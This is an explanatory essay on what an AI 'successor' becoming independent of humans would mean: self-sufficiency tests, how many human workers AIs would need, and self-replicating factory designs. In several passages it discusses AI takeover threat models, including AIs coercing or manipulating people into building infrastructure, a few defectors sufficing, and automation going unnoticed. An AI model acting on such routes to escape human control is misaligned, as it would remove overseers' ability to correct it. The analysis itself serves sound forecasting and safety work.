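# What self-sufficiency would mean for an artificial successor's independence from humans

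## What is an artificial successor, and what could its independence from humans mean?

An artificial successor is a population of AI systems, together with the machines that sustain it, that carries on an advanced civilisation after humans have gone or leads one that still includes them. None exists. Writers on robotics, philosophy and AI safety use the idea to think about what might come after humans, and many suppose that a successor would eventually become independent of the people who built it. They use "independent" in quite different senses. It can mean that the machines could keep going without human help, that humans could no longer get their way by threatening to withdraw that help, or only that no human gives the orders.

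The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought robots would take over human culture roughly as children take over from their parents. The machines of his day still needed "parental care", but he wrote that sooner or later machines would know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, with no further role for human genes.

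Humans lose a race in Moravec's story, but in *Life revolution scenario* (2023), Yamakawa and Matsuo of the University of Tokyo proposed that humans deliberately hand over to a society of "digital life forms" (reproducing life forms that run on digital computers). They worry that organisms that multiply without limit end up fighting over resources, and that modern technology makes such fights capable of destroying the whole biosphere. Digital life forms might avoid this because they could lie dormant until there was work for them and could share an overall goal. *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) instead presents much the same society as a foundation that could support human society. Yamakawa still wants it to sustain itself, because he thinks it would be too large and intricate for humans to manage.

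In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider a scenario in which a worsening climate or a run of incurable viruses is slowly killing off humanity. People might then build humanoid robots as "heirs", some imitating particular individuals and others carrying general human knowledge and experience. The robots might well lack consciousness, but Lavazza and Vilaça argue that they would still preserve part of what is valuable about the human world, and might even restart biological life from chemical components. No humans would be left to repair the robots or to do anything else the robots could not do for themselves.

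People disagree sharply about whether any artificial successor would be good, but working out what its independence would consist of doesn't require settling that question.

### What a successor would run on

A present-day AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which developers produce by training the model on data. The file is easy to copy, but running each copy takes computing power, which comes from chips. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with a heavy supply of electricity. Chip plants, called fabs, make the chips by etching circuits into thin silicon wafers, using lithography machines that other specialised firms supply. The chain also includes mines, power stations and the transport that links everything together. If machines are to do the physical work along this chain, they also need robot bodies of some kind, which someone or something has to build. The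 whole chain is called the AI production stack.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) how a population of AIs would need this chain to keep growing. Cotra suggests that the population could at first run more copies of itself on its existing hardware by distilling its models into smaller ones and making its code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, more copies would require more quartz from the mines, more wafers, more buildings and more power sources. Even without growth, robots would have to repair and eventually replace power equipment, chips and buildings as they wore out.

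People currently do most of this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of humans. She says she would really like a detailed map of the stack, with a count of the people and machines at each step.

The list of parts could also change. Cotra imagines that a very advanced successor might run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours out of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is speculative, but a successor would need chip engineers, human or artificial, only as long as it ran on silicon chips.

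### Material, bargaining and political independence

A successor is materially independent if it can persist and grow without human labour or knowledge. Its need for each could end at a different time. Yamakawa and Matsuo describe humans and digital life as useful to each other for as long as people have intellectual abilities that computers cannot reproduce. After that, humans may still be useful for physical tasks they do better than robots. Better robots would end this too, and only humans would then benefit from the relationship. Yamakawa expects superintelligence within a decade and self-sustaining digital life several decades to a few hundred years later. Even if those dates are wrong, a successor could conceivably be far more intelligent than any human and still depend on human labour, such as electrical work.

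Material independence depends on what would happen if human help stopped, so a successor could have it while humans are still helping. It also takes more than skill. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. She gives the example of AIs that know how to run the power supply but have never done it, because human crews still build and maintain the plants. If those crews died tomorrow, the AIs might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed, though she allows that they might find some clever way out. So the robots have to be in place already, or close to it.

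A successor is independent in the bargaining sense if it can refuse humans' demands when they threaten to stop work, and can withstand the consequences of refusing. This independence comes in degrees and can change over time. A successor that cannot make chips but has a twenty-year supply in a warehouse can turn down almost any demand this year. By the nineteenth year, its position is much weaker unless it has learned to make chips.

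Humans could not gain bargaining power over a materially independent successor by threatening to withdraw their help, because it would not need that help. But they could make other threats. A successor that mined its own quartz and built its own robots might still give in to people who could bomb its power stations.

Political independence means that no human commands the successor, and it could arrive well before material independence. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee describes a society in which one AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though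 he hopes people would not put up with it.

I would put a lot of weight on that last hope, because it is where the bargaining sense comes in.

In Lee's picture, the AI gives every order but depends on people to carry them out. If these workers all stopped together, the data centres would eventually shut down, but if they could not organise a stoppage, the AI's dependence on them would give them very little bargaining power.

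### Self-sufficiency and self-government

Self-sufficiency (getting by without outside inputs) and self-government (not being subject to another party's commands) are easy to confuse because both are ordinarily called "independence". An agent can have both, neither, or either one alone.

| | Governs itself | Subject to another's commands |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-sufficient** | A castaway living off an island | A colony that feeds itself but has its rulers abroad |
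| **Not self-sufficient** | A trading state that imports its food | A present-day AI model in a data centre |

The trading state would go hungry if all its suppliers stopped selling, yet no foreign government writes its laws. Having many suppliers helps, since no single one can starve it. The colonists would eat as well as before if the ships from the ruling country never came again, but they still obey that country because of the garrison, or out of habit or loyalty.

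A successor could easily begin in the colony's position. Cotra expects that once AIs can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers will race to automate because automated production would be faster and cheaper. If she is right and the machines keep doing what their owners tell them, people will be in charge of a production stack that could run without them. This could happen without any rebellion, and the owners may not notice when they stop being necessary.

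The table simplifies the castaway's case. He probably has an axe from the wreck and cannot make another, and he will leave no descendants. He persists for a lifetime without growing, but a civilisation has to replace both its tools and its members.

The AI model's operator can switch it off or retrain it, and people keep its hardware running. A model that escaped its operator's control would move one column to the left in the table but stay in the bottom row, still needing electricity and spare parts. Yamakawa and Matsuo called the digital systems of their time "far from self-sufficient", and Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AIs clearly lacked the range of abilities they would need to survive and grow alone.

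Something humans built need not stay in that bottom row for good, because dependence is about what would happen to it if help stopped now, not where it came from. Moravec's comparison with children illustrates this, since a newborn needs constant attention and an adult does not, though the adult has the same parents. Inheriting human culture doesn't rule out independence either. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that culture to go on shaping a society of artificial successors after the last human has died, and its influence would need no living human to sustain it.

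Humans could do much of the work of making a successor self-sufficient. Cotra notes that AIs might get there partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure. Once the infrastructure was built, its human origins would matter only if humans had to keep supplying something, such as a component that only they could make, or tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers use but have never written down. Whether any such dependence would remain is an empirical question, and authors differ on what the obstacle is. Moravec wrote as if knowledge were what the machines lacked. Lavazza and Vilaça think that an AI truly self-sufficient in energy is a long way off unless it can build high-performance robots from scratch.

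### One machine, one firm or a whole economy

So far "the successor" has meant a single thing, but whether it could be self-sufficient depends on how much that thing includes. No individual robot is going to make its own chips, just as no individual person makes their own antibiotics. Yamakawa and Matsuo write that, with current technology, an AI system could reproduce itself completely only if it included facilities such as a chip factory. They conclude that we would have to imagine a life form the size of a factory, which might be easier to create in space.

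The system that has to be self-sufficient may be much larger than a factory. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, objected that it is very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy, since somebody also has to mine the ores and organise the logistics. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile where robots can do 99 per cent of the work, but a person still has to be there for the remaining one per cent. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over these scattered jobs more or less together, so nobody would have to automate each one separately. If such robots turn out to be good enough, that answers the worry about thousands of obscure jobs. But Cotra in effect concedes Collier's point about size, because the self-sufficient system would have to include mining, logistics and a large part of ordinary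 industry.

When asking whether an artificial successor is independent of humans, the sensible unit to consider is all the machines together, without any of the people. Cotra draws roughly this boundary when she speaks of a population of AIs together with its physical infrastructure. A single firm is too small a unit. Google, for example, designs some of its own AI chips but relies on TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to fabricate them. If AIs and robots ran both companies and all of their suppliers, Google would need nothing from any human, but it would still buy nearly everything it used and so be far from self-sufficient as a firm. Using the whole present-day world economy as the unit doesn't work either, because it is already self-sufficient with humans inside it.

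That boundary suits the material sense of independence but fits the other two less well. A population can survive without a single will, but it needs something like one to refuse an offer. If many AI-run firms compete, each might accept terms from human customers or governments for fear that a rival would accept them first, even if the firms together could do without humans. Humans face a similar problem, because they can threaten to withdraw their labour only if enough of them act together. Command can also vary within a self-sufficient population, with one AI-run firm answering to a government and another to nobody.

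## How could one test whether machines can do without humans?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used a thought experiment to define a self-sufficient AI population in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She imagines that every human suddenly dies and the AIs keep everything already built, including their chips, the factories and power stations that support them, and any robots that work there. The AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely, meaning until it approached hard physical limits. She expects that growing so far would involve colonising space, but a reader who thinks this impossible can use the Earth's carrying capacity for AI as the limit instead.

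Cotra wanted something more definite than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual label for AI that can do most of what people can do. Definitions of AGI use phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks", which she thinks people interpret in massively different ways. A story in which all humans have died is harder to misinterpret. She also studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and the story is directly relevant to takeovers in which AIs kill all humans, because AIs that did this before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

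### What the machines would have to do

The machines would need electricity immediately. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants, that many parts of the system can break, and that someone has to manufacture the replacements. To keep the power on, the machines would soon have to make repairs, and then manufacture parts. Chips would take longer to fail. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, lasts about five to seven years. A population that could repair everything except its chips might appear to function normally for several years before it dwindled.

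Under Cotra's definition, the AIs also have to multiply, which eventually means more mines, chip plants and power stations. Cotra thinks that growth over many orders of magnitude would repeatedly use up whatever the machines relied on, so they would have to keep finding new raw materials and sources of power. Their industry might also heat or pollute their surroundings enough to threaten them. Dealing with these problems would take new science, eventually far beyond anything humans have done. A robot workforce that could do every job in today's factories but learn nothing new would manage for a while and then fail.

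She also thinks the AIs might have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids. This makes it hard to judge self-sufficiency from experience, since the AIs might run smoothly for a century only because no bad storm occurred.

Nobody knows whether human civilisation meets the last few of these demands either. If the machines lasted five hundred years and then failed because of a shortage that humans could not have solved, their failure would not be due to the lack of humans. When Cotra puts a date on her definition, she refers to AIs that could probably keep living and growing for centuries. That seems a more reasonable standard for independence from humans than growth to the limits of physics.

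### Having the ability and having the robots

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a similar definition. In a post on X that Coinlive reported, he counted an AI as AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had disappeared. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure, but he thought it captured how many people distinguish AGI from the AI they are used to. They see AGI as a form of life that can support itself rather than a tool that constantly needs people.

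In his thought experiment, Buterin gives the AI a body, whereas Cotra allows it only the bodies that exist at the time of the test. AIs that knew how to run the power supply but had too few robots to do it might easily meet Buterin's definition but fail Cotra's.

Cotra regards this sensitivity to deployment as an advantage. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed, and she wants her definition to expose any disagreement on this point. The drawback is that if AIs fail under her definition, one can't tell what is missing. They might lack the skill to run a chip plant, or they might only lack robots, in which case the answer could change as fast as factories can build them. Anyone using the removal test to judge how much time is left would also want to ask Buterin's question.

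### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

So far the answer has been yes or no, but in a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross one after another. The sector's output is *Y* when humans and machines work together, *M* when the machines work alone, and *H* when the humans work alone.

The machines reach adequacy when *M* is greater than zero, so that they can produce something unaided, however little. They reach parity when *M* is greater than *H*, so that losing them would reduce output more than losing the humans would. They reach supremacy when *M* is greater than *Y*, so that removing the humans would raise output.

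Farming has not reached even the lowest of these. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle, output would fall to zero and people would starve, just as they would have done a thousand years ago. Yet Cotra reckons that yields would also fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because humans and machines are complements, so each makes the other more productive. One can therefore infer almost nothing about what machines could do alone from a statement like "machines do 90 per cent of the work".

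Her example of supremacy is chess. A human paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by always playing the move their own program picks, but the human contributes nothing and costs money to feed. Buterin also used chess to illustrate his separate definition of superintelligence, which is met when a human in the loop no longer adds to productivity.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole production stack. Only production bears directly on the removal test, since a brilliant automated research team would still go dark when the power failed. (She does expect such a team to produce AIs that could learn the physical jobs quickly.)

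Self-sufficiency lies somewhere between adequacy and supremacy in AI production. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a population runs on a million chips that last six years each, so about 167,000 wear out every year. With human help, the stack makes 500,000 new chips a year.

- If the machines alone could make 50,000, they would be adequate, but the population would shrink. It would level off at 300,000 chips if output held steady, and would shrink further if output fell because there were fewer machines to run the factories.
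- If the machines alone could make 200,000, they could replace every worn-out chip and still expand. Provided the rest of the stack held up equally well, they would be self-sufficient. But an owner who dismissed all the humans would lose 60 per cent of output, so the humans would keep their jobs.

In the second case people would still work at every chip plant, making the machines more productive, though the machines could manage without them. Counting workers would overstate the machines' dependence on people there and understate it at Lee's Chilean mine, where the last worker does one per cent of the work but the mine stops without them. So neither the number of people employed nor the amount they earn is a good guide to whether the machines could manage alone.

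### How many humans, and which ones

Cotra thinks complete self-sufficiency would come fairly late and that some weaker milestone will probably matter more to policymakers. In her conversation with Lee, she suggests two ways to weaken the standard. One can ask how many humans a given population of AIs would need, and whether those humans would have to be experts or could simply follow the AIs' directions.

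Cotra imagines an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who take directions through earpieces. Lee accepts the general idea but thinks the number would be more like tens of millions. If a thousand bodies were enough, he argues, the AI wouldn't need people, because it could get by with bad robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra then explains that she has in mind millions of robots, with thousands of humans doing the tasks the robots can't, like the person in a nearly automatic factory who picks things up and puts them down. Lee still disagrees, because somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawl under buildings to connect it, and these jobs are spread all over the world, so a small group living in one place couldn't do them.

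Neither of them has a count of the people AIs would need. Cotra would like someone to make one and track it over time, partly because the number affects how an AI takeover might go. If the AIs needed a million people, they would have to win over or coerce a large and scattered workforce, but if they needed only a few hundred, a small group of willing defectors might be enough.

A head count can mislead, however, if it ignores what the people know. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remained. This is a small removal test in which the remaining humans stand in for the machines. He thinks restarting the chip plants could quite possibly take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. On his view, a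 few thousand engineers could matter more than a million labourers. Cotra replies that AIs might have learned these jobs in training, since automating them would be profitable, or might be able to work them out by trial and error. The AIs would then need people only for manual work, and could replace one worker with almost any other.

Such a test could also count two different things. Cotra asks both how many bodies are necessary to sustain an AI population of a given size and how many humans could die without affecting the AIs. The answers differ whenever the machines have passed self-sufficiency but not reached supremacy. In the example with 200,000 chips a year, the machines need no humans, but they would lose 300,000 chips a year if the humans died. Cotra's guess for the present, tens of millions, refers to how many people the AIs need.

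### Different kinds of human support

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, varies the kind of help and leaves the number of helpers open. He lists 21 technologies that machines would need for long-term survival, from self-repair to resource acquisition, and considers how hard each would be to acquire under four conditions. (He had language models rate the difficulty.)

- With full support, humans guide and oversee the AI systems and give direct physical help.
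- With remote support, humans operate equipment from a distance and send resources.
- With no support on Earth, a group of AI systems has to acquire the technologies without human aid.
- With no support in space, a group of AI systems has to do the same in near-Earth space.

Yamakawa asks about the help machines get while they are becoming self-sustaining, while Cotra asks what happens if help stops afterwards. Machines might need people's help for thirty years to get every part of the technology stack working, and then need none. So a finding that AIs could not develop the technologies alone would be no evidence that they couldn't keep using them alone.

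The space condition also includes human help, because Yamakawa assumes that humans have separately solved the basic difficulties of building the facility in space. In Cotra's test, the AIs inherit everything humans have built on Earth. Both tests therefore rule out only further human support. That doesn't make either test unfair, but the results depend heavily on what the machines have at the start.

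*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a more gradual course. Early machine operations in space would still import high-precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts from Earth, but would make more of these themselves as their industry developed. On this account, dependence on resources that humans control is a matter of degree and could eventually end. It also suggests measuring how long a base could keep working if supplies from Earth stopped, which is more practical than Cotra's measurement. A base that could last five years is closer to self-sufficiency than one that could last five months, even though both would eventually fail.

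### Sudden and gradual removal

Cotra's test is strict because all humans die at once, leaving the machines no time to train or to build more robots. If humanity instead died out over fifty years, as in the slow decline that Lavazza and Vilaça imagine, people could spend those years writing down what they know and handing over one job after another. Machines that would fail completely if everyone died tomorrow might have excellent prospects after fifty years of such preparation.

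Sudden removal is the relevant test if the worry is that an AI might attack humanity this year, since the AI would have to live with the immediate consequences. To learn whether machines could succeed a fading humanity, it is better to imagine humans disappearing gradually, because that is closer to the real situation and sudden removal would make the machines look more helpless than they are.

### The stocks that people would leave behind

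If humans disappeared, they would leave behind warehouses of spare parts, parked vehicles and a very large number of working chips. AI Impacts stresses in a post that the grid and the chip supply depend on people, and concludes that an AI that killed everyone before securing its whole supply chain would risk dooming itself. A reader objected that the post overlooks obvious partial workarounds. For instance, a small group of robots might run a few computers on solar panels instead of the grid, and build more robots out of scrap. Neither side has shown whether the robots could learn to make new chips before the scavenged ones wore out.

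Stocks like these make survival time alone a poor measure. If the population with a million chips switched off 99 per cent of them and kept them as spares, it would run 10,000 chips at a time. Each chip lasts six years in use, so if chips in storage did not decay, the machines could survive for 600 years without making any new ones.

Cotra has good reason to insist on growth, because a population living on what it inherited can stretch its supplies but can't keep multiplying. The test should be whether the machines *could* grow, since a population might choose to stay at a certain size. Even then, it would need the ability to grow. Machines that could only just replace their losses in an ordinary year would never make up what they lost in a bad one, and enough bad years would wipe them out.

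### Removing the humans but keeping the biosphere

The removal test takes away people but leaves rivers, forests and a mild climate. Lee lists logging among the jobs that still require humans, so the economy he has in mind uses trees as well as loggers. A successor that took over that economy would still need timber and fresh water.

Relying on resources such as Earth's air and water would not make the successor dependent on humans. It would be self-sufficient in the way human civilisation is, even though humans could not live without plants. But success on Earth would not show that the same machines could manage in space. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* says that a machine civilisation would not need Earth-like habitability. This is plausible for the machines themselves, but an industry that had developed with air and water readily available would have to replace many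 of its processes before it could operate without them.

### Whether anyone could tell

Even with all these details settled, people might not know the answer when it mattered. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research and development and many robots are working, but humans still do odd jobs throughout the production stack and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

The obvious test would be to remove the human workers and see whether the machines could carry on, but the losses would be large. Cotra makes this point about AI research, where she thinks it will be hard to notice when AI becomes adequate, meaning able to make progress without humans. Perhaps tens of thousands of AI agents, left alone for years and writing mostly terrible code, would eventually advance the field a little. No company would hand over its research to find out, because at that stage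 it would give up nearly all its progress. Chip-plant owners would have even less reason to try, since an idle plant loses money every day.

A cheaper trial would remove all the staff from a single plant for a month. That would reveal any job that people have to do daily or weekly. It would miss a repair needed once in ten years, and the plant would still receive parts from suppliers that had kept their staff. A production stack could therefore fail even if every plant in it had passed such a trial, one at a time.

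AI Impacts argues that an AI planning to do without humans would face the same uncertainty. It could not be confident of running an entire supply chain until it had tried, and even robots with perfect hands would have to learn the particular skills. Humans would also find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to discover that it was lying about its goals. This is reassuring if the AI has to build a separate supply chain in secret, but much less so if companies automate the existing one, as Cotra expects. The AIs would then get most of their practice through ordinary business, and an observer would see nothing unusual.

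## What do self-repair and self-reproduction each contribute?

Machines wear out, so a population that cannot get new parts can only shrink. Suppose it has a million AI chips and loses 15 per cent of the working ones each year. The average chip would then last a little under seven years, which is towards the top of AI Impacts' estimate. The number of working chips would halve roughly every four and a quarter years, leaving about 444,000 after five years and about 197,000 after ten.

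Starting with more chips helps little. With two million instead of one million, the population would reach any given size only four and a quarter years later, because the number of chips halves in that time. To last a century longer, it would need more than eleven million times as many chips. This assumes that spares age as fast as chips in use. If spares didn't age in storage, doubling their number would double how long they lasted, as with the earlier population that kept most of its chips in storage.

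Redundancy, meaning more working parts than the job needs, protects a system much better when something replaces failed parts. Suppose a data centre has two power supplies, either of which could run it alone, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year. If a robot replaces any failed supply at the start of each year, the chance of ending a given year with neither working is 1 per cent. If nothing replaces them, the chance that both have failed by the end of the tenth year is about 42 per cent.

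Salvage also keeps more robots working for longer. Suppose 1,000 robots each have one arm and one controller, and each part has a 20 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of the other. Without salvage, a robot stops working as soon as either part fails, and about 107 robots remain after five years. If the robots can move good arms onto bodies with good controllers, about 328 remain. That is about three times as many, but the number still falls every year. If controllers failed faster than arms, some working arms would be left without controllers to run them.

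### Robots that take parts from other robots

In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings and from other robots. The robots are made of identical motorised bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnetic connectors at their ends. Single bars joined into flat shapes, some of which then folded themselves into three-dimensional robots. One tetrahedral robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster than before.

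People supplied every bar complete with its motor, battery and electronics. The robots could rearrange bars but not make them, so however well they salvaged, they could never increase the number of working bars. That number would fall as bars failed, just as the number of working chips would.

The experiments suggest that salvage is easy when a robot has only one kind of part and every part fits every other. It would be much harder in a chip plant, where most parts of a machine fit only that machine. Identical bars also have a drawback, because when a bar's battery dies, its working motor goes out of service too unless something can open the bar and change the battery.

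### Why complete repair needs the same factories

In a paper on self-reproducing factories, Freitas and Zachary (1981) define repair as anything a machine does to itself that does not increase the number of machines, their designed mass or their complexity. Changing a fuse counts as repair, and so does replacing every part one after another. Under their definition, a machine replicates when it completely manufactures a physical copy of itself.

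Complete self-repair and self-reproduction differ mainly in how much a population's factories have to make. To last, a population has to replace everything that wears out, including the tools that make the replacements. At the failure rate above, keeping a million chips running takes 150,000 new chips a year, and making them requires most of the AI production stack. Doubling the number of chips in a year would take 1,150,000 new ones from the same kinds of factory.

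Whether something counts as repair or reproduction also depends on the unit being considered. When a factory builds a robot to replace a broken one, the robots have reproduced, but the civilisation has only repaired itself. A population can therefore persist even if no individual machine can be repaired, as long as each one contributes on average at least one working replacement before it fails. Nobody repairs failed AI chips today, yet the stock of chips keeps growing. But careful repair cannot save a population if even one essential part has no source of replacements.

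Reproduction adds growth, which can make production far faster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a NASA working group that considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. An ordinary factory of that size would take 6,000 years. If the equipment could first make more equipment like itself, the job would take less than 20 years.

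Copies can also go elsewhere, so a local disaster or an exhausted mine does not end the whole population. Each new copy can follow an updated design, whereas a machine kept in excellent condition through fifty years of repairs may be badly out of date.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

People long doubted that a machine could make another as complex as itself. One objection was that it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this problem after the Second World War.

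His machine has four parts. The constructor builds whatever a description specifies, the copier duplicates descriptions, and the controller tells the other two when to act. The fourth part is a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, stored on something like a tape. The machine reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has a blank tape.
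2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The new machine is now the same as the old one was at the start, so it can do the same again.

The copier can duplicate a tape without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The description therefore does not have to describe itself, which avoids an endless regress. The machine must follow the description to build its offspring, and must also copy it into the offspring. Without that copy, the offspring would work but could not reproduce.

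Living cells work in much the same way. They read their DNA to make proteins and, separately, copy it for the next generation. In both cells and von Neumann's machine, offspring inherit changes to the description, because the constructor builds the altered part and the copier duplicates the altered instructions. They would not inherit a dent in the parent's casing, because it leaves the description unchanged.

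Von Neumann described one version of the machine only informally. It moves about in a "sea" of loose parts, picking them up one by one until it finds the part it needs. For a rigorous proof he used an imaginary grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states and responds to its four neighbours. The grid version can produce a whole new machine, but *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that it has very little ability to repair itself or other machines. It cannot examine an arbitrary cell to find out what state it is in, so it could not find the fault in a broken machine.

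Repair therefore requires inspection, which von Neumann's method of reproduction does not. Richard Laing, a computer scientist who worked on the same NASA report, designed schemes in which a machine examines its own structure. The machine could then compare what it finds with its stored description and treat any mismatch as a possible fault. A machine with both abilities could also check its offspring for construction errors.

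Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but his machine assembles copies of itself from loose parts that are supplied to it and are already quite sophisticated. Freitas and Gilbreath take this to the extreme with a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. When a working robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, there are two working robots. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but whoever built the row did nearly all the construction. Wyder and colleagues' robots do more than plug in a fuse, but they also depend on parts that arrive almost finished.

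### Closure of matter, energy and information

A system has complete closure if it can provide everything that its own reproduction requires. Freitas and Gilbreath divide this into three requirements:

- Matter closure means that the system can obtain and shape all the materials and parts it needs.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form.
- Information closure means that it can direct the whole process itself.

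A system with complete closure can still use sunlight and ore from its environment, provided that it collects them itself. It does not need humans to supply finished parts, such as bearings, or engineering advice.

Closure is hard to achieve because filling one gap tends to create others. If a factory cannot make ball bearings, the designers can add a machine that does, but the factory may not be able to make that machine's parts. Suppose that a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and that each kind requires, on average, 0.5 new kinds. The additions are 500, then 250, then 125, and so on, and the list levels off at 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new ones, the list levels off at 10,000. If each requires one or more, the list grows without limit and the factory can never achieve closure.

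Using the same standard parts in many machines keeps the list of parts short. But even a finite list could require a large factory. Freitas and Gilbreath noted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

The factory also has to make enough of each part, fast enough to meet its needs. If it needs 10,000 bearings a year and can make only 9,000, it is 1,000 short even though it can make bearings.

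### NASA's self-reproducing lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design such a system came from a 1980 NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara. Freitas and Merkle recount that the organisers had informally decided to avoid full self-reproduction, which was controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, then arrived and insisted that somebody consider it. Four participants formed a team to do so. One of them, Robert Freitas, later edited the study's report and co-wrote the later accounts of it, so the report and those accounts are not independent assessments of the design.

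The team proposed to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. In the first year its robots would melt lunar soil into a floor, put up a roof of solar cells and unpack a round factory 120 metres across. After that, mining robots would dig soil, a chemical section would extract the elements, a fabrication section would turn them into parts, and an assembly section would put the parts together. The factory would use about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

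The team picked the 100-ton figure as a trial value, partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much and partly because it lay between earlier estimates. They then made rough estimates for the subsystems, which added up to between 63 and 146 tons. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and present the design as a proof of principle.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, but did not insist on complete information closure because people on Earth could direct the factory by remote control. A factory run that way would supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but would still stop if its operators stopped directing it.

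To check the materials, the team listed the elements that the factory contained and added whatever it would need to process them. They then looked for what those additions required, and repeated this until the list stopped growing. It came to 18 elements, whereas American industry used 84. For each element they worked out an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of lunar soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

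$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

Here $O_n$ is the element's share of the finished factory, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers. The team assumed $E_n$ was 0.93 for every element.

Suppose a factory is 60 per cent iron and 1 per cent carbon. The soil in the team's data is 13.2 per cent iron, so the iron for a kilogram of factory takes about 5 kilograms of soil. It contains only 104 parts per million of carbon, so the carbon takes about 103 kilograms. If the same soil passes through every extraction step in turn, the robots have to dig enough for the element that requires the most soil, which here is carbon.

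With the team's list of 18 elements, the factory would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass, or 4,500 tons for a 100-ton copy. With all 84 industrial elements, it would need 2,984 kilograms per kilogram, or nearly 300,000 tons per copy. Leaving out the exotic elements made complete closure look feasible.

This is reasonable evidence that the Moon contains the right ingredients. It is much weaker evidence that a 100-ton factory could turn them into every part it needs, since making a working chip takes much more than having silicon in the soil. For the parts, the team relied on outline designs and general arguments. One argument was that a finite number of machines must be able to make a finite number of parts, which is true, but that number could be a million. Another was that industry on Earth already makes all its own machines, but it relies on people to do so.

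The study also mentions "vitamin parts", the 4 to 10 per cent of a system that would have to come from Earth. These figures come from earlier plans for space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The vitamins were things like microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. In the team's full design, Earth would send only the seed and perhaps instructions. The team thought importing 5 to 10 per cent might make better economic sense, because a factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials from modest amounts of soil, but the last few per cent required ten to a thousand times as much digging.

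NASA's new leadership decided not to fund the plan. In its first stage, a computer with robot arms would have assembled another computer and set of arms from ready-made sections. Later the arms would have worked from smaller components, and only in the third stage would they have built the machines that make the components. More than forty years later, the robots in *Robot Metabolism* join ready-made sections, which is close to the plan's first stage.

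### When the missing 4 per cent is the chips

Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 96 per cent of each copy and imports the other 4 per cent, or 4 tons. If every factory copies itself once a year, there will be 1,024 factories after ten years, and the 1,023 copies will have needed 4,092 tons of imports.

Shipments of 4,092 tons have produced 102,300 tons of factories, but the factories need more imports every year, reaching 2,048 tons in the tenth. If suppliers could send only 40 tons a year, the factories could build only ten copies a year, however many factories there were. Their number would stop doubling soon after it reached ten and would then grow linearly. If suppliers sent nothing, the factories could build no more copies.

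If the missing 4 per cent consists of all the chips, the factory can still produce 96 tons of machinery for each copy. But the copy will not work, because its mining robots cannot steer, nothing controls its furnaces, and its computers have no processors.

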